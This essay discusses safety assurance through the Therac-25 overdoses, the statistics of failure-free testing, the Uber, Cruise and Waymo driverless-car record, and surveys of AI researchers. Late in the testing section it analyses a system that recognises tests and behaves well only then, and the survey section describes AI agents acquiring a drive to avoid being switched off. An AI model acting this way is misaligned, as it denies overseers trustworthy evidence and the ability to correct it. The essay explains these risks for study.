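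The Therac-25's software read the operator's choice of beam and began setting up the machine, but missed any change made in the next eight seconds. When the Tyler operator changed X-ray to electron within that time, the screen showed the new choice and a separate task moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. An operator who typed more slowly would not have triggered the error. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which of two activities happens first.

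The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a loop several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. After reaching its maximum of 255, the counter rolled over to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the full-strength beam came on with the mirror in its path. AECL could repair the fault by giving the counter a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one each time.

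### Why repairing one fault was not enough

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It did assign probabilities to the computer selecting the wrong energy (one in 100 billion) and the wrong mode (four in a billion), but AECL gave no justification for either number, and both apparently covered only hardware faults.

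When AECL repeated the analysis after the accidents, it used a single rate of one failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. But an outside consultant also inspected the code for the new study. He could not express high confidence in the parts that controlled the beam's energy and spread, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

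AECL's first remedy for the Tyler fault, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the hazard and demanded a proper plan. The two were still negotiating that plan in January 1987, when the counter fault injured the patient at Yakima. A senior FDA official then wrote that he was not convinced there were no "other software glitches that could result in serious injury".

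He had good reason to doubt it. Repairing one fault gives little information about how many remain. The repairs were also hard to check. An FDA reviewer found that AECL's own test data seemed to prove that the Tyler repair did not work, and AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence for independent protection. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription and found the same software fault that had killed patients at Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate circuits prevented the beam from coming on. AECL's final changes to the Therac-25 included a circuit that stopped the beam after one abnormal pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. The FDA could not say it had found every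 software problem, but it was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe.

### Which gaps caused the accidents

The clearest gap between safety advice and AECL's practice began in autumn 1985, when a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one and to make dose-rate faults force a full restart. AECL did not install the device and only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. Four of the six overdoses came after the regulator's letter.

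The turntable device would probably have prevented the last accident. It might not have caught the Tyler fault, in which the turntable moved to the position the operator had chosen, but a forced restart would have made it harder to give the March patient a second dose.

Hospitals did not know about one another's accidents. US rules required manufacturers to report injuries, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress changed the law in 1990. AECL had no reliable way to follow up reports either. It is harder to say whether the programmer knew about race conditions. He left AECL in 1986, the lawyers never managed to question him, and the company's employees could not describe his training.

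Science also had a gap, because nobody could show that a complicated program had no dangerous faults left. AECL could have made the Therac-25 much safer without solving that problem, since its own Therac-20 already had interlocks that worked even if the software was faulty. The original decision to leave out the interlocks is harder to classify, because AECL knew about them but seems to have sincerely believed that software could replace them.

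### What a clean test record can prove

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if operators at Yakima pressed "set" at random moments, they would hit the skipped check about once in 256 presses. A tester who pressed the button 100 times would miss the fault with probability (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 68%.

Testers usually know n and want to learn about p. They can ask how large p could be before a clean record would become very surprising. Statisticians often draw that line at a 5 per cent chance:

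(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than about 3/n. A system with a higher probability would pass all n trials less than one time in twenty. The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true probability may be much lower or even zero.

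A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and a million support a bound of 3 in a million. If each of the 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems made one request, a failure rate of 3 in a million would mean 2,100 failures a week. A single failure in a test of n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running side by side.

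By the same rule, AECL could have learned little from its testing. Even if all 2,700 hours were free of failures and typical of hospital use, they supported only an upper limit of one failure per 900 hours on average. The Tyler hospital treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. Counting each patient as a trial, that record was compatible with a serious accident rate as high as about one in 170 patients.

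### Why very high reliability is out of reach of testing

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied similar reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. If the target were one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system.

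They also considered whether developers could repair faults as they found them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft target. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last. Across the six programs, the equivalent figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

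Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist whom Butler and Finelli quote, had pointed out that a system might be this reliable without anyone being able to confirm it in an acceptable time. He and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in 1993 that engineers had no way to validate such extreme figures for systems that depend on software. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the same difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

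These conclusions apply mainly to systems in constant use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. An emergency system that rarely acts can therefore be much easier to assess than a control system that acts ten times a second.

### Proof, redundancy, simplicity and experience

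Mathematical proof can cover every input, while testing covers only a sample. But Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only when engineers design the system to make it possible. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. Looking back after three decades, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that almost all software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If she is right, proof would have helped more with the Therac-25's unusual coding faults than with most later accidents.

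Redundancy means having a second system ready when the first fails. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just one in a hundred failures of the first program coincides with a failure of the second, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Measuring how often both programs fail together would take just as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

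This is a strong objection to relying on several versions of the same software, but it applies less to the Therac-20's circuits, which worked differently from software and had a much simpler job. Engineers could inspect and test a circuit that stopped the beam without understanding the whole program. They could not assume that the circuits and the software were perfectly independent, since one power failure or design mistake might disable both, but the circuits did stop a real fault.

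Simpler designs help for the same reason. They have fewer interactions to examine and can make proof feasible. A simpler system may do less, but designers can reduce this drawback by having a small, separate part control the dangerous action and allowing the rest to be complicated.

Ordinary use can provide far more hours of operation than any laboratory test. A million copies of a product can accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months, and similar arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to show that it is safe. But those hours are evidence only about the system that people used, and only if someone notices and reports the failures. An update may introduce new faults, and moving software into a different machine can make existing faults dangerous, as happened with the Therac-25.

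Some safety programmes don't try to predict rare failures. Leveson praises the US Navy's SUBSAFE submarine programme, which bases decisions on observations, measurements and tests that someone can verify. Before the programme, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years, and it lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a loss rate below one in 18 years. This is good evidence of a large improvement, although the record alone doesn't show how much of it came from the programme rather than from other changes in submarines and how the Navy used them.

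### When the arithmetic no longer applies

The 3/n rule depends on independent trials and on test conditions like those of real use. Even ordinary users can break these assumptions. The fuses at Chicago might blow three times a week while new students were learning, and then not blow again for months. Someone who tested the machine in a quiet month could have recorded a long run without failures that was little help in predicting how often the fuses would blow with the next class. Similarly, a thousand slight rewordings of one question may provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

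Attackers deliberately break the rule's assumptions. The rule measures how often software fails when inputs arrive as they did in the test, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make it fail. A fault that affects one input in a trillion may never appear in testing, yet someone who has found that input can trigger the fault every time. The failures also stop being independent, because the attacker can repeat the input or share it with others. Hager showed on a small scale how a rare fault can become repeatable. The Tyler fault had appeared twice in about two years, but with some practice he could produce it at will. Testers can hire people to attack a system, and a failed attack is useful evidence about the methods they tried, but it does not give the probability of failure against a cleverer attacker or a new method.

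A system that can recognise a test creates another difficulty. Suppose it recognises a fraction d of the tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, and in real use, it fails with probability p. The average failure probability during testing is then (1 − d)p, and the bound on failures in real use becomes:

p ≈ 3/((1 − d)n)

If the system recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, a million clean trials provide only as much evidence about real use as a thousand trials it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, more trials of the same kind provide no evidence about real use. Testers can't work out how many tests the system recognises from the clean record, because a system that never fails would produce the same results as one that behaves well only during tests. They need other evidence, such as records of real use or an examination of how the system works. They can also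 limit the harm with protections outside the system, like the Therac-20's circuits, which could block the beam regardless of what the software did.

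## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Developers of driverless cars face the same problem of rare failures as the makers of the Therac-25 did, but they have to test their cars among people who never agreed to take part. A driverless car scans the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classifies each object, predicts where it will go and plans a path around it.

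Uber, Cruise and Waymo have put self-driving cars on American streets. One of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

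| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
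| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It could have predicted that she would cross the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The designers had also not included jaywalking among the things a pedestrian might intend to do.

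The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour after a one-second delay that Uber had deliberately built into its software. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software only slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

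The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. As with the Therac-25, the developers had disabled a simpler, independent protection without fully replacing it.

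The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber for the way it relied on her. People are poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had made the task harder in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in less than a year supervisors had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

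Recognising a person with a bicycle at night is a hard technical problem, and Uber could reasonably expect its software to fail sometimes. But it knew that people jaywalked, because it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

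The crash therefore resulted mainly from a gap in practice, and Uber's quick repairs support that reading. Within nine months Uber had moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay enabled. It had also removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation, a new version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

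### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Cruise later said that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, which would be sensible after a minor side collision. But the woman was trapped underneath, where the car could not detect her, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

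Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day. Staff planned to play a video of the whole accident and answer questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed Cruise's fixation on correcting news stories that said it had caused the original collision. They did not interview the regulators, so this is largely the employees' account.

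A bad connection cannot explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. NHTSA required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the accident, even though it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced that the company had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge and would pay $500,000.

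The fines were small for a company of this size. NHTSA had already imposed one of $1.5 million, according to The Verge (2024), and the utilities commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise suffered far more from losing its permit, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended three weeks after the accident. The department said it had learned of the dragging only from another agency. Cruise replaced its senior managers and cut staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

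The omission mattered for safety. Almost any car might have hit a person thrown in front of it, but a car that drives off with someone underneath has a design fault that every other car running the same software may share. Regulators who heard only about the collision had no reason to take the fleet off the road. AECL had done something similar when it told the Yakima hospital that it knew of no other such injuries.

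### Waymo's safety case and expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its system is ready for the road. As Waymo describes the process, engineers group the possible hazards, set a standard for each group, and test every candidate release of the software against those standards. The tests cover the vehicle itself, how it drives, and how the company operates it. The case as a whole has to show that no unreasonable risk remains.

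One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who always has their eyes on the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but Waymo built the simulations, set the standards and decides whether it has met them.

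Crash records from real use provide a later check on the safety case. Waymo began carrying the public without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and added other cities gradually. It was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Expanding in stages limits the harm from a new fault, but it leaves uncertainty about new conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, for instance, so the data is little help in predicting how the cars would handle snow.

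Some faults appeared only after the cars were in wide use. Waymo recalled its software in May 2025 because cars had hit gates and chains, and again in December because cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA was already investigating the school-bus problem, and opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so a company that looked only at its crash rate could miss the danger.

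### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Comparing Waymo's reported crashes per mile with those of human drivers would be unfair, because Waymo has to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It compares the number its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

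The human figures come from police records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. Researchers exclude freeway driving and keep only passenger vehicles. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates differ even between parts of one city. For crashes causing any injury, they also raise the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

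Waymo's results for its 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 imply the following totals:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance matters most in the last row because the count is small. According to Waymo's 95 per cent confidence interval, a fleet that averaged anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

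The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark and those involving pedestrians were 93 per cent below, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. That makes sense, because even a careful driver has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind. The reduction in all injury crashes was also larger in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Los Angeles (65 per cent).

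There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so doing better than that average does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Some Waymo cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, although this can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments. The allowance for unreported injuries is also uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. The comparison also leaves out any crash that a Waymo car helped to cause without making contact.

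Peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, including an analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re led a separate study with Waymo that used insurance claims instead of police reports. A later study of 25 million miles, still under review when Waymo described it, found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90 per cent when compared with drivers of newer cars, which partly answers the objection about old cars. But Waymo took part in this work too, and Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

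The crash counts also start with reports that Waymo files with NHTSA, the regulator that Cruise misled. Waymo uses police reports to classify the serious cases, and injured people and other drivers have their own reasons to report crashes. It would be difficult to hide enough crashes to account for a difference of 841 injury crashes, but much easier to distort the count of serious ones, because a handful would change the result.

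### Are 275 million miles enough?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its own rate was no higher:

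3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's larger fleet has been much faster. It had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and was adding about 4 million a week. At that pace it would have reached 275 million in early July.

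Driving 275 million miles settles the question only if there are no deaths. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so its published figures cannot establish that there were no deaths. They do suggest that there were no more than three fatal crashes, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three to about 710 million. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

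The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. If a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo and dies, a count based on involvement would include the death in Waymo's record. A fair benchmark would count human-driven vehicles in the same way.

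A fleet much safer than human drivers could still easily fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half that rate would average 1.5 deaths and have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have about a 55 per cent chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous, and passing it shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that proving a 20 per cent improvement would take billions of miles.

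No company drives billions of miles with one version of its software. Waymo combines results from many releases because each release alone has too few crashes to compare, so the total describes a series of related systems. That total supports confidence in the next release only if Waymo finds any new faults when it prepares the safety case. No company has publicly shown that its fleet has driven enough miles to establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. There is already strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than average human drivers on injuries in the places where they operate.

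### Does the need for safety slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the need for assurance slows the spread of AI where mistakes can do serious harm, even if its capabilities improve quickly. A new method may work in a laboratory long before anyone can depend on it. Organisations then have to make it reliable in their own setting and satisfy regulators, and they learn about its rarer failures only as people use it.

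Waymo fits this description best. It expanded over several years, and each stage gave it evidence for the next. But this does not prove that it grew slowly because of safety assurance. Cars and sensors cost money, cities need detailed maps, and a company may avoid snowy cities because its cars cannot drive in snow, as well as because it has not shown that they would be safe there.

Uber is a harder case for the argument. Its cars were prototypes, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that nobody had adopted them yet. But Arizona did not ask for a safety plan before allowing Uber to test them on public roads. The need to convince customers may slow the sale of a product, but it doesn't protect pedestrians while prototypes are being tested. Cruise did need a permit, and losing it helped to end the business. But Cruise lost the permit only after someone had been badly hurt, and only because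 another agency passed on information that Cruise had left out.

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also causes harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo estimates that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days when it drove 4 million miles a week. But the case for an early release depends on showing that the cars are already safer, which Uber had not done.

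General-purpose AI reached the public without a comparable stage. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone with an internet connection in November 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that most people use it for low-risk tasks, and that hospitals still have good reasons to move slowly before letting a model choose treatments. That is a reasonable defence of their argument for institutions, but it works less well for individuals. A parent who asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give is already using it for a safety-critical task, and no hospital or regulator has any say in that decision.

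Chatbot developers have no real equivalent of Waymo's crash comparison. A car company can count miles and injuries, and the police already keep records of how often human drivers crash. To make a similar comparison for medical advice, a developer would need to know how many people acted on an answer, how many came to harm, and how those people would have fared if they had asked a pharmacist, searched the web or done nothing.

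## What AI researchers know about safety research

Because chatbot developers have no equivalent of Waymo's crash comparison, they depend more on what researchers have already learned about how AI systems fail. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to measure how familiar AI experts are with this research by asking which safety concepts they knew.

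### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that funded the survey.

About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, probably because some dropped out before the question about their work. A total of 86 would include only 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers.

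Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table combines the two lowest answers.

| Term | Meaning | Never or only heard of it: all | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
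| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which a program learns from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
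| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

Self-preservation is the usual example of instrumental convergence. An agent can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so agents with very different tasks could all have a reason to avoid being switched off.

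Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but this does not match his table. The table shows that 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The 21 per cent were those who knew it well or fairly well. Field repeats the mistake in his discussion, and quoting it makes researchers seem to know less than they reported.

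### Tools or agents

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated and people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

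| Statement (shortened) | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
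| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

The industry respondents were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. With 14 people, though, two or three different answers could change the order. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered these questions.

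### Knowing the word and knowing the failure

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His data provide some evidence for this. Only 15 per cent of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

But the safety researchers account for part of that difference. The seven of them averaged 1.29, so none can have agreed with the statement. If they all knew the term, leaving them out would narrow the gap from 26 percentage points to roughly 20. Field also found a correlation of 0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, but this explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

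The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field ran an experiment that could have helped settle this, randomly giving respondents one of four short readings, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and he could not show that any reading had an effect. This is slight evidence against the idea that information would change sceptics' minds, though five minutes of reading is far less than it takes to learn a subject.

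The larger difficulty is that people can know about a failure without knowing what safety researchers call it. For example, 43 per cent of Field's respondents had at most heard of the term "empirical risk minimisation", although they obviously knew how to train a model and anyone who does so uses some version of the idea.

The same may be true of instrumental convergence. About half the respondents (51 per cent) agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, although 63 per cent were unfamiliar with the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent accepted the best-known example of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. One respondent, who sounds like a sceptic in Field's terms, doubted that neural networks could ever produce human-level AI but still warned against letting one directly control a vehicle.

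The terms also differ in how useful they are to someone about to release a product. A developer could make a chatbot that gives medicine doses safe without knowing anything about coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight is more relevant, because human evaluators can already reward answers that sound convincing but are wrong. It would be more worrying if the 58 per cent who did not know this term were also unaware of that problem. Even a developer who has noticed the problem may miss the existing research because they do not know the term, and spend months rediscovering published results.

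Field's survey gives reasonable evidence that many researchers had not read the theoretical safety literature, but much weaker evidence that they did not know how their systems fail. Someone running a survey could measure that knowledge by describing a chatbot and its tests to researchers and asking them what might still go wrong.

The familiarity figures are probably too high, because people interested in AI safety were more likely to answer. Including safety researchers raises the figures further.

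The safety researchers knew less about standard machine learning than the other respondents, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields. This could matter because someone who understands a possible failure in theory may not know how to find it in a real model. But the respondents included very few safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship, so the finding may not apply to safety researchers at large companies.

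### Other surveys

Researchers appear much more familiar with AI safety when a survey describes it more broadly. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading conferences, reporting the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3 per cent of respondents said they were not at all familiar with it, and 15 per cent said they were very familiar.

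A researcher who had worked on making image recognition reliable could truthfully claim to know about safety in 2019 and still never have heard of instrumental convergence, so the difference from Field's results does not mean that researchers' knowledge of safety declined between the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers rated preventing critical system failures slightly higher than the American public did, and rated aligning AI with human values significantly lower.

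Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022, presenting standard arguments about the risks and asking for their reactions. Field took his nine statements from 42 of these interviews. He reports that Gates found machine learning researchers preferred material that was technical, less philosophical and written by people in their own field. If that is right, few people know about safety research partly because of how safety researchers present it.

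The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey from December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 72 per cent of respondents wanted more AI safety research. About half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control.

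The share of AI researchers wanting more safety research was 47 per cent in 2016 and 68 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' survey, although the definitions changed between the surveys. This suggests growing support but doesn't show growing knowledge, because a person can want more safety research while having read almost none of it.

Question wording can also change the answers a great deal. In the 2024 survey, researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio also mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question, though someone can consider a catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about something else.

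None of these surveys measures what staff at the frontier companies know about how their systems fail. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six research venues, and companies building frontier models now publish less there, so their staff are probably underrepresented. In 2019, university researchers were more likely to respond than industry researchers. Field's 14 industry respondents may not have worked at frontier companies.

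Interviews can reach people whom large surveys miss, but like surveys, they usually ask for opinions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, outside researchers will find it harder to learn how the most capable systems fail.

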